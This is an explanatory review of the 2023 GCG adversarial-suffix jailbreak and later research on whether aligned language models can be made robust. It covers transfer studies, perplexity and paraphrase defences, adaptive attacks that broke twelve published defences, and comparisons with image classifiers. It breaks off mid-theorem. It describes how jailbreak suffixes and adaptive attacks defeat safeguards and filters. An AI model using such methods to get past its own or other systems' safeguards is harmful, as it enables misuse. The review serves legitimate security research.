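# The reception of the GCG attack and the debate over whether aligned language models can be made adversarially robust

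## The 2023 attack paper and the public reaction

The Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack, or GCG, is an automated method for finding text that makes a safety-trained chatbot answer requests it normally refuses. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) introduced it in July 2023. The team, most of whom worked at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, built the text on small models that anyone can download and found that it also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial products. The New York Times covered the result on the day of publication. The result raised the question of whether language models will prove as hard to secure as image classifiers, which researchers still debate.

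A large language model learns to continue text by training on a large part of the public internet, including pages about weapons, fraud and other subjects that its developer does not want it to repeat. The developer then trains it further on sample conversations, refusals and people's ratings of its answers. The result is an aligned model, which in the literature on these attacks means a language model trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. AI research also uses "aligned" in wider senses. The extra training does not delete the unwanted knowledge. Zico Kolter, one of the paper's authors, told an audience in December 2023 that developers had only "plastered over" it (Kolter (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*).

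A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Early jailbreaks were written by hand. Users told ChatGPT that it was in "developer mode" or asked it to play a chatbot without rules, as Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* describes. Meanwhile, research on image recognition had introduced the adversarial example, an input designed to make a model misbehave. GCG combined the two ideas by generating an adversarial suffix, which is text, often gibberish, that the attacker adds after a request to make the model comply. The usual measure of such an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which it gets the forbidden output.

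GCG needs white-box access (the attacker must be able to see the model's internals). Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give the public only black-box access, so users see just the model's answers. The attack therefore threatens their products only if it transfers, meaning that a suffix found on one model also works on another.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that made an agreeing opening to the reply more likely, rather than a particular harmful answer, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on and answer. Searching over text is harder than searching over images because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by small amounts. The method therefore uses the model's gradients, which estimate how small internal changes would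 affect the reply, only as a rough guide to promising substitutions. It tries a sample of those substitutions, keeps the best and repeats. To get a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different harmful requests, the team searched for a single suffix that succeeded on many requests and several open models at once. Most of these components already existed, but earlier automated searches had done poorly against aligned models, as Carlini and colleagues had documented a month before.

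In direct attacks, a single suffix succeeded on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, and 84 of 100 to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### The transfer test

To attack the commercial models, the team built suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two open model families, and tried them on 388 harmful requests. The attack success rates below are from Zou and colleagues. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and their developers have long since replaced them.

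| Model | Developer | Request alone | Best short suffix | Best combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM-2 | Google | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude-1 | Anthropic | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude-2 | Anthropic | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any one of four suffixes worked, so it measures how often an attacker who can keep trying succeeds, rather than the chance that a given suffix works. Attackers can realistically keep trying against a public chatbot. PaLM-2 also had a harder test than the other models, because its answers varied from run to run and the team drew eight each time, counting the attack as a success if any of them complied.

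One author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. The paper prominently displays an example of Claude-2 producing harmful text, but this required a hand-written preparatory exchange. The automated attack alone succeeded against Claude-2 on about eight of the 388 requests.

The team had not planned to test commercial systems. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had bypassed the safeguards on Meta's open chatbot and were discussing the finding when Zifan Wang decided to try the same text on ChatGPT.

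### The press coverage

Metz (2023) reported the work in the New York Times on 27 July, in *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots*. He wrote that the researchers had shown how "anyone could circumvent A.I. safety measures and use any of the leading chatbots" to produce nearly unlimited harmful information. He added that the companies could block particular suffixes, but that the researchers knew of no way to stop all such attacks, and he quoted Kolter as saying, "There is no obvious solution."

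The three companies replied in general terms, and in the remarks Metz quoted, none disputed the result or promised a fix. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that the company was researching ways to thwart such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". Hannah Wong of OpenAI thanked the researchers for disclosing the attacks and said that OpenAI was consistently working on robustness. Elijah Lawal of Google said that its chatbot, Bard, had important guardrails that Google would keep improving.

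Outside experts were blunter. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked at Google, called the paper "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink how it built guardrails. He thought a run of such discoveries might lead to legislation. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who had helped test ChatGPT's underlying technology before its release, said the work showed "very clearly" how brittle the defences were.

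Metz also linked the attack to a dispute over open models. Meta had recently let anyone use its language technology, and critics feared that this would spread powerful AI without much control. Meta replied that openness speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks. After GCG, critics could now argue that freely available models had been used to develop attacks on closed ones. Supporters of openness also had support from Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, who told WIRED that the study showed how much open models matter to the study of AI's weaknesses.

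In August, WIRED ran a story under a headline that went further than the Times had: "A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots—and No One Knows How to Stop ...". Solar-Lezama found it unsurprising that language models had adversarial examples, but "extremely surprising" that an attack built on a generic open model worked so well on several proprietary ones. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton took it as given that people would misuse chatbots, and hoped that safety researchers would focus less on aligning models and more on protecting the systems that misuse would hit, such as social networks.

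Within hours, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, tried a published suffix on ChatGPT and reported that "it worked exactly as described" (Willison (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). This was a single trial on one product, but it showed that an outsider could reproduce the effect by copying and pasting.

### What the coverage left out

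Neither Metz nor WIRED gave success rates, and without them the phrase "any of the leading chatbots" is too strong. Claude-2 almost always resisted the automated attack, and GPT-4 withstood even the combined attack on more than half of the requests. The exaggeration began in the paper itself, where a single prompt was described in an early caption as one that "consistently circumvents the alignment" of commercial models, including Claude. The paper's own table does not support this for Claude-2.

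Zou and colleagues are more careful later in the paper, where they ask whether alignment is making models more robust. They call it "very notable" that the attack succeeded less often against the newer GPT-4 than against GPT-3.5, and very rarely against Claude-2, but they give two reasons to distrust this pattern.

One possible explanation is that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made it in some sense a small copy of GPT-3.5. Research on images had already established that attacks transfer more easily between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. The high figure for GPT-3.5 might therefore reflect its similarity to Vicuna, and GPT-4 and Claude-2 might look strong only because nobody had built the attack on copies of them. Zou and colleagues proposed making such copies to test this. If similarity explains the GPT-3.5 result, the headline figure overstates how well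 the attack transfers to unrelated models, which weakens the paper's larger claim. But similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack also worked on Claude-1 and PaLM-2 for many requests.

The other reason is that Claude's chat interface appeared to filter incoming text before it reached the model, so a low success rate there might be little evidence of the model's own robustness. Zou and colleagues expected attackers to get around such filters, as they always had in image recognition. Kolter took a similar view in his talk five months later. He acknowledged that Anthropic had made Claude considerably more robust, but said that his team could still break it with some manual work, and he inferred that their automatic search was not yet good enough.

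The coverage could also have included more about how severe the harm was. Matt Fredrikson, a co-author, said in Carnegie Mellon's account that the direct harm from making a chatbot produce toxic text "may not be especially severe" for now. He was concerned instead about autonomous systems that act without human supervision. Kolter agreed, saying that a probably useless tutorial from ChatGPT on stealing a car is "just not that big a deal".

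### The decision to publish

Metz reported that the team had informed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI only "earlier in the week"; the paper also lists Meta. The team released its code and some working suffixes but withheld others to limit misuse. Because the code was public, anyone with enough skill and computing power could make new suffixes, so withholding some could slow down only people who wanted ready-made ones.

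On the paper's public web page, Zou and colleagues argued for full disclosure. They said that the techniques were straightforward, that similar ones had already been published, and that any dedicated team would eventually have found them. Because handmade jailbreaks were already circulating widely, they considered the added harm small at the time. They expected the risk to grow as people connected language models to autonomous systems, and they wanted users to know about the weakness before then. Their argument depends on the limited abilities of models at the time, and it would be weaker for a model that could give real help with a weapon.

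The published strings soon stopped working, and WIRED reported that each company had blocked the exploits in the paper. But Kolter gave the magazine new suffixes that still worked on OpenAI's and Google's chatbots, and said his team had thousands more. In December he said that, as far as he knew, the companies had only filtered out the exact string that had appeared in the press, probably because so many people were pasting it in.

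Kolter also described a stronger defence that seems to have been temporary. For a while in the autumn, the attacks had failed on ChatGPT, which would begin an answer and then withdraw it. He guessed that OpenAI had added a second model to check the output and had later removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, though he could not confirm this.

### How far the transfer claim held up

Later studies confirm that suffixes transfer between some models, but they do not support the impression the paper's title gives that suffixes transfer reliably. Researchers disagree partly because they count successes differently.

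In October 2023, Zhang, Guo and colleagues repeated the GCG procedure in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* and concluded that the attack is not strongly transferable. They scored every reply twice, first by checking for stock phrases of refusal and then by asking another language model whether the content was harmful. On ChatGLM, an open model not used in the search, 62.5% of replies contained no refusal phrase, but only 21.0% counted as harmful. On a model called Marcoroni, the two figures were 95.4% and 49.6%. The suffix had often removed the refusal without producing harmful content. In one case, the model mistook stray words in the suffix for part of the task and wrote a harmless programming example. The study was limited because it compared GCG with the team's own competing method, tested one suffix for harmful content on four small models, and relied on a small model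 as judge. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) supports the point about scoring. It finds that scoring replies by their opening words greatly overstates success compared with judging their meaning, and that success falls as models get larger.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) made the most direct challenge in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They built three suffixes on each of the three combinations of open models that the 2023 team had used, then tested them on 13 open models. They used a separate safety model to judge the answers and counted only the increase in harmful answers over what each model gave without a suffix. Transfer was erratic, and suffixes did not transfer even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat. The type of alignment training made a large difference. Suffixes had little effect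 on models trained on people's preferences between answers, and the average increase was zero for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were far easier to break.

Meade and colleagues said that none of this contradicts the original data. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4, but put little weight on either result because OpenAI might have patched its models in the meantime. GPT-3.5 does not fit their pattern well, since OpenAI had also trained it on human preferences. A plausible explanation for the transfer is that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations. They claimed only that GCG does not reliably find a reliable universal suffix, not that one cannot exist.

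*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports transfer rates of 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 17.0% for GPT-4. These rates are much closer together than the 2023 figures and well below them, but above the 9% that the original attack reached on Llama-2.

By 2025 the question had largely shifted from whether suffixes transfer to when they do. The largest study of this question, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025, with Kolter as a co-author), produced 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. It relies on the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Requests that produce only weak activity along this direction are easier to jailbreak, and the suffixes that transfer best shift the model's activity furthest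 in the opposite direction. Similarity of meaning between two requests hardly predicts whether a suffix for one will work on the other. Suffixes built on the better-defended Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than suffixes built on Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2.

Individual suffixes also differ a good deal. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that some work on many unseen requests and others on few, and that the widely effective ones dominate the model's processing just before it begins its reply. Two teams can therefore reach very different conclusions about the same method if one publishes its best suffix and the other reports an average.

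Two studies from 2026 suggest that a suffix's success on another model depends most on how closely the two models are related. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) used suffixes from 20 open models against an undefended Mistral-7B and succeeded on 36% of attempts. Within a model family, suffixes worked more often when the two models' internal representations were more similar (a rank correlation of 0.91). Across families the correlation was weakly negative, so this similarity does not explain why a suffix sometimes works on an unrelated model. The choice of requests also mattered. On a different benchmark, with suffixes from five source models, the success rate against Mistral was 11.8%.

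Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested commercial models of the GPT-5 generation. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for jailbreaks. Strings that had already succeeded on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, Hofer and colleagues searched for strings on only one small model, whereas the 2023 team combined several to improve transfer. Their results therefore leave open how often strings from a multi-model search would succeed.

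## Laboratory tests of attacks and defences

In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, automated text attacks hardly worked on aligned chatbots. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) investigated whether this was because the models were robust or only because the attacks were poor.

"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" tested two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three models: GPT-2, an older model with no safety training; LLaMA, which could chat but had no alignment training; and Vicuna, which was aligned. Each attack could insert up to 30 tokens into the user's side of a conversation, and it succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase. When the inserted tokens came after the user's question, ARCA, the stronger attack, succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. When the tokens came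 before the question, the figures were 67%, 2% and 6%, so the unaligned LLaMA resisted at least as well as Vicuna.

To find out whether the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built harmless test cases with known solutions. After the word "Barack", a language model almost always writes "Obama", whatever came earlier, but after "The first name [Barack" it will probably write a closing bracket. The team searched for such rare exceptions by brute force, putting up to a million different token sequences in front of a fragment of Wikipedia text and recording what the model wrote next. The rarest output, with a probability of about one in a million, became the target. They then ran the attacks on the same case, and an attack passed if it found any text that produced the target. Since brute force had already found a solution to each case, any attack that failed was too weak.

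ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. GBDA solved 3.1%, and 9.5% with the extra tokens. The team ran this check only on GPT-2, because brute force on larger models took too much computation, and reasoned that attacks that fail on an easy model are unlikely to do better on an aligned one. The 8% success rate on Vicuna was therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

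Carlini and colleagues then attacked open models that read images as well as text. These models turn a picture into numbers and feed them to a language model alongside the words, so an attacker can search over pixels instead of text. Altered images produced the chosen toxic output 100% of the time on all four models tested (LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4). These were small research models, and they gave poor advice once attacked.

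The team conjectured from these two results that a better text attack would make aligned models produce harmful output. The image attacks showed that some inputs to the language model had this effect, and the test cases showed that existing text attacks failed to find solutions that existed. The results did not prove the conjecture, because many of the number patterns that an image can produce correspond to no text. GCG confirmed it a month later with its 98% success rate on Vicuna-7B. Part of the rise from 8% to 98% came from an easier task rather than better searching, because the older attacks had to produce a specific toxic phrase and GCG only had to get the model to comply.

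### The first defences and shared benchmarks

By September 2023, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues at the University of Maryland had tried the standard kinds of image defence against GCG (*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, 2023). They began with a filter for gibberish, which blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns low probability to the text. The filter caught every GCG prompt aimed at four small open models and 99% of those aimed at a fifth. A stricter version, which checked the prompt in short stretches, caught them all. It also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts, a rate that Jain and colleagues called untenable if flagged prompts are simply discarded. They thought the filter more useful as a trigger for further checks.

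They also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model saw it. This cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack, and on Guanaco from 96% to 33%, close to the rate without an attack. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10% to 15%. A third defence, adversarial training, teaches a model to refuse attacks by including them in its training data. Producing a single GCG string could take hours, so the team trained on attacks written by people instead, and GCG still succeeded 95% of the time.

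Unlike many later teams, Jain and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. They changed GCG to search for text that was both effective and fluent, which proved difficult. Their best variant still worked on the model 52% of the time but got past the stricter filter only 32% of the time. An attacker with white-box access to the paraphraser could defeat it more easily, because GCG could find text that made a paraphrasing model repeat an adversarial string word for word.

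Jain and colleagues cautiously concluded that language models might be easier to defend than image classifiers. GCG needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image model, so a defence that required even more could have practical value. They also argued that researchers should stop treating white-box attacks as the main test, because a company can keep its filters secret and someone who holds a model's internals can retrain it to remove the refusals without needing a suffix. All this depended on searches for adversarial text remaining weak, which they said might or might not last.

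The perplexity filter, which blocks prompts that look like gibberish, held up for about a year. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes an adaptive attack, built on a different search method, that got past such a filter and succeeded against Llama-2-7B, a model with strong safety training. This filter was set to let through 99.9% of ordinary prompts, so it was much more lenient than the earlier one, which flagged one in ten. The result shows that a filter lenient enough for daily use can be beaten, but the attack was not tested against the stricter filter.

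Meanwhile, attack papers were multiplying, but their results could not be compared because they used different test set-ups. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine in earlier work. The length of the reply that testers let the model write before scoring it, a detail that had been neglected, could change an attack's success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench standardised such details and supplied 510 harmful behaviours to test, 110 of them involving images. Most of the behaviours were in a separate test set, which developers were not supposed to use to tune their methods. HarmBench also tested automated judges on difficult cases, such as replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, and found that many commonly used judges handled them badly.

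Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences. They found no attack that worked well against every target and no defence that stopped every attack. Robustness did not depend on model size, which conflicts with the later finding in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that attacks succeed less often on larger models. They also showed that adversarial training could work if it included strong automated attacks, and reported the best resistance to GCG up to that time.

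A second shared benchmark, JailbreakBench, appeared the same year. In 2025, Ben-Tov and colleagues described GCG-family attacks as a standard tool for automated red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Using a standard attack makes results comparable, but it also lets defenders design for that one attack. A defence can stop GCG by detecting gibberish or disrupting the attack's search, but neither makes the model less likely to answer a harmful request written in plain English. Researchers who tested only against unmodified GCG, or against a list of old jailbreaks, repeated the mistake that Carlini and colleagues had exposed in 2023 of treating a weak attack's failure as evidence that a model was robust.

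In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had first reported attack success rates near zero. The team included Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and Florian Tramèr, who had worked together on the 2023 paper. It used four kinds of attack: gradient-based search in the style of GCG, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search run by a language model, and attacks by people. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

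| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
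| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Data Sentinel is the clearest example of how a standard GCG test can miss a defence's weaknesses. It gives a detector model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the system treats the text as an attack. In the original tests it caught almost every attack, including those made with GCG, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time with readable text produced by reinforcement learning.

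Circuit Breakers, a defence that GCG's first author, Andy Zou, helped develop, has been tested against both existing attacks and the adaptive attack, so the results can be compared directly. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak research, tested it against 13 existing attacks on two models. The defence cut the attack's success rate by more than 60% in 21 of the 26 combinations of attack and model. It stopped none of the adaptive attack's attempts.

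The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario and produced 265 working attacks against Spotlighting alone. The team compared the participants with the evolutionary search on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, 100%. This shows that a defence that survives automated testing may still fail once it is public, but not that a typical expert beats the program, because the comparison was between one program and a crowd.

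Nasr and colleagues called gradient-based attacks on language models, the family that includes GCG, "still unreliable" and recommended the other three approaches, although a gradient attack did reach 96% against RPO. In image recognition, gradient methods that needed little compute had broken defences better than any person could. With language models, people often do better because the automated searches are slow and need careful tuning, while a person can try an idea, read the reply and adjust.

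The results in the table may not carry over to commercial chatbots. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers faced jailbreaks, while the other ten defences faced prompt injection. Attackers of the filters could also see how confident the filter was in each verdict, which a company can withhold. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, because they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, saw value in making attacks require more computation. Both positions are reasonable. Worst-case robustness, meaning resistance to the strongest attack that exists, matters most if a single success would be disastrous. The amount of computation an attack needs matters more against casual misuse, and Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping filters as one layer of defence because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

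Adapting an attack is also getting easier, because AI agents now devise stronger attacks themselves. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents whose methods beat more than 30 existing ones, and proposes such automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defence.

### Evidence that models can become harder to attack

The best experimental case for optimism comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models resist attacks better when they reason for longer. The team did not train the models against the attacks or warn them about the attacks. It changed only how much the models reasoned, and separately varied the attacker's resources.

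Many of the tasks were artificial so that failures would be unambiguous. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker used to try to make it answer 42. In most such tasks, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most settings when the team planted instructions in web pages that the model had to read.

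Forty human red-teamers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks found at other levels worked 36% of the time on the lowest level and 19% on the highest. Longer reasoning therefore roughly doubled the number of attempts a skilled attacker needed, but attacks still succeeded far more often than the near-zero rates in the arithmetic tasks.

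The exceptions include the kind of request that GCG was built for. When an automated attacker could freely reword requests for harmful information, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this more to the scoring than to the model: the attacker often found a harmless version of the question, which OpenAI's policy allowed the model to answer, and the automated judge still counted the answer as harmful. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves the benefit of longer reasoning least certain where the line between acceptable and harmful is blurred. The team also found a prompt that made o1-mini cut its reasoning short, which made it easier to attack. They did not test GCG itself. The closest attack they tested fed optimised numbers directly into the model, which ordinary users cannot do. More reasoning still helped in nearly all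 tasks, but an attacker who could add more of these inputs soon succeeded almost every time.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, later confirmed that more inference-time compute makes smaller open models more robust, but found that longer reasoning makes models less robust if attackers can see it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* notes that the benefit also fades when attackers have access to the model's gradients or can supply images, but argues that extra reasoning can still be made to help in those cases.

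The benchmark by Xu and colleagues compares ten models released between 2023 and 2025. Averaged over the 13 attacks, the success rate was 59.2% on GPT-3.5, 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.8% on o1-mini. Xu and colleagues suspect that reasoning about safety rules, extensive red-teaming and layered safeguards explain the improvement, though they did not test these causes separately. Age alone does not explain it, because the average was 61.8% on Qwen3-235B, one of the newest models. The improvement also varied by attack, and one attack still succeeded 68.5% of the time on o1-mini and 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Like most such comparisons, this one used existing attacks, and it left out GCG, so it shows progress against known methods but provides little evidence about the worst case.

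Ben-Tov and colleagues examined the internal activity of small models and traced GCG's effect to the few tokens that the chat software inserts between the user's message and the reply. When they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to those tokens, the jailbreak almost always failed. When they copied the activity at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, the failed attack usually began to work. GCG thus depends on a narrow and identifiable mechanism, at least in these models.

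They turned this into a defence that needs no retraining. While the model processes a prompt, the defence weakens the strongest 1% of the signals passing from the user's text to those tokens. On three small open models, GCG's success fell from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24%, while scores on ordinary tasks fell by about two percentage points at most. This is a better trade-off than the early filters and paraphrasers offered. However, the team tested the defence on a fixed set of 1,500 GCG prompts that attackers had made without knowing about it, and most of the 12 defences had also passed that kind of test. The team also used the discovery to strengthen GCG, making its suffixes up to five times as likely to work on new requests.

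### The limits of testing

One working attack is enough to prove that a defence fails, but no experiment can prove that a defence is secure. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and how informative that result is depends on how hard the testers tried. Carlini and colleagues had proposed in 2023 that a failed attack should be trusted only if the same attack can solve cases with known solutions. This check makes a negative result more informative, but an attack that solves every such case may still miss something that a better one would find.

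Twelve broken defences are good evidence about the methods researchers used in 2025, and they justify doubt about the next defence built the same way. But pessimists cannot conclude from them that no defence will ever succeed, because a claim about every possible defence needs a mathematical argument.

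## Theory and the comparison with image recognition

Zou and colleagues wrote on the web page for their 2023 GCG paper that it was "unclear whether such behavior can ever be fully patched". They noted that similar attacks had been a very difficult problem in computer vision for ten years, and said it was possible that "the very nature of deep learning models makes such threats inevitable".

This passage contains three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that attacks on image classifiers have been hard to stop so far, which is a matter of record. A stronger claim is that nobody yet knows how to stop them, which is close to Kolter's remark to the New York Times that there was no obvious solution for chatbots. The strongest is that no method can ever stop them, which Zou and colleagues raised only as a possibility. Ten years of failure is weak evidence for this last claim, because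 problems often stay open for decades before someone solves them.

### The record in image recognition

Researchers attack an image classifier by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice, so that it names the wrong object. They fix the largest permitted change in advance, which makes results comparable. The leaderboard RobustBench uses a standard set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, and reports each model's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly under attack. When someone finds a more damaging attack on a model, the model's score goes down.

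The table covers two sets of images. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and the limit is 4/255. The ImageNet figures come from *RobustBench*, the software package by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that accompanies the leaderboard.

| Images | Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
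|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best listed (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training, 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet | Best listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The leading models all use adversarial training, which here means training on altered images. Increasing the scale of the model and its training data improves robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, well above the best figure in the table, for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

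Other approaches have a poor record. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35% on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, hardly better than no defence. Croce and colleagues count more than 3,000 papers on the subject and say that it is often unclear which methods work, because many only make gradient-based attacks harder to run. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recall in *Position* that newer attacks also defeated detectors meant to spot altered images.

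Adversarial training also makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Where figures existed for an ordinary model of exactly the same design, the adversarially trained model was on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test. Zou and colleagues gave this loss as one reason developers almost never use the best image defences. They also mentioned the computation these defences require and the narrow range of attacks they cover.

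In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who built the best CIFAR-10 model, estimated how much further the method could go. They trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of data and extrapolated the trend. They projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90% and that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

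In a small follow-up study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because the attack had changed roughly one in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target for this test. The best model scores about 74%, which is about 16 points below human performance.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a reason the problem has lasted. They studied the set of all images that a classifier confidently puts in one class, such as "cat". A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Real pictures of one class vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions, but an ordinary classifier's "cat" set extends along about 3,060 and includes images that look like noise to people. Because the set extends along so many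 dimensions, almost any picture of a dog lies very close to an image that the classifier labels a cat. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where these sets had fewer dimensions, although even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than people's seem to have.

Neither study shows that robustness is impossible. The 90% ceiling applies to current training methods and to a flawed test. The geometric explanation rests on a correlation and a simplified model. If it is right, finding a way to train networks with much narrower categories might solve the problem. Salvatore and colleagues warn that aligning a model's behaviour over all possible text and images may be even harder, but they measured only how networks classify images.

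### How language differs from images

Automated attacks are harder to run against language models than against image classifiers, because words cannot change by small amounts as pixels can. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as extremely inefficient and close to random. This slows attackers, but it also makes it hard for defenders to generate strong attacks to train against or to tell whether a failed attack means that a model is robust.

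In other respects the attacker of a language model has more freedom. An image attack has to leave the picture looking the same, because if it turned a cat into a dog, "dog" would be the right answer. The author of a jailbreak can add gibberish, invent a story or write many pages, because the harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the user typed. The 73.71% on CIFAR-10 is therefore a result against a small, fixed set of changes, and no comparable limit exists for what someone may type into a chatbot.

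A successful attack is also harder to define for language models. An image classifier's label is right or wrong, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and people without specialist knowledge struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work. Researchers use language models as judges, but these make mistakes and can be attacked too. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge may score almost perfectly and still miss the harmful outputs that the judge misses.

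Chatbots are easier to defend than image classifiers in one respect. An image classifier must resist errors in every direction, such as cat to dog and dog to cat. A chatbot's safety filter mainly has to stop harmful requests from passing as safe, since few users would disguise a harmless request as harmful. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, used this asymmetry to build a defence with a mathematical guarantee.

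### A theorem about behaviour that training weakens

The most direct argument for impossibility concerns the model itself, without any filter. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

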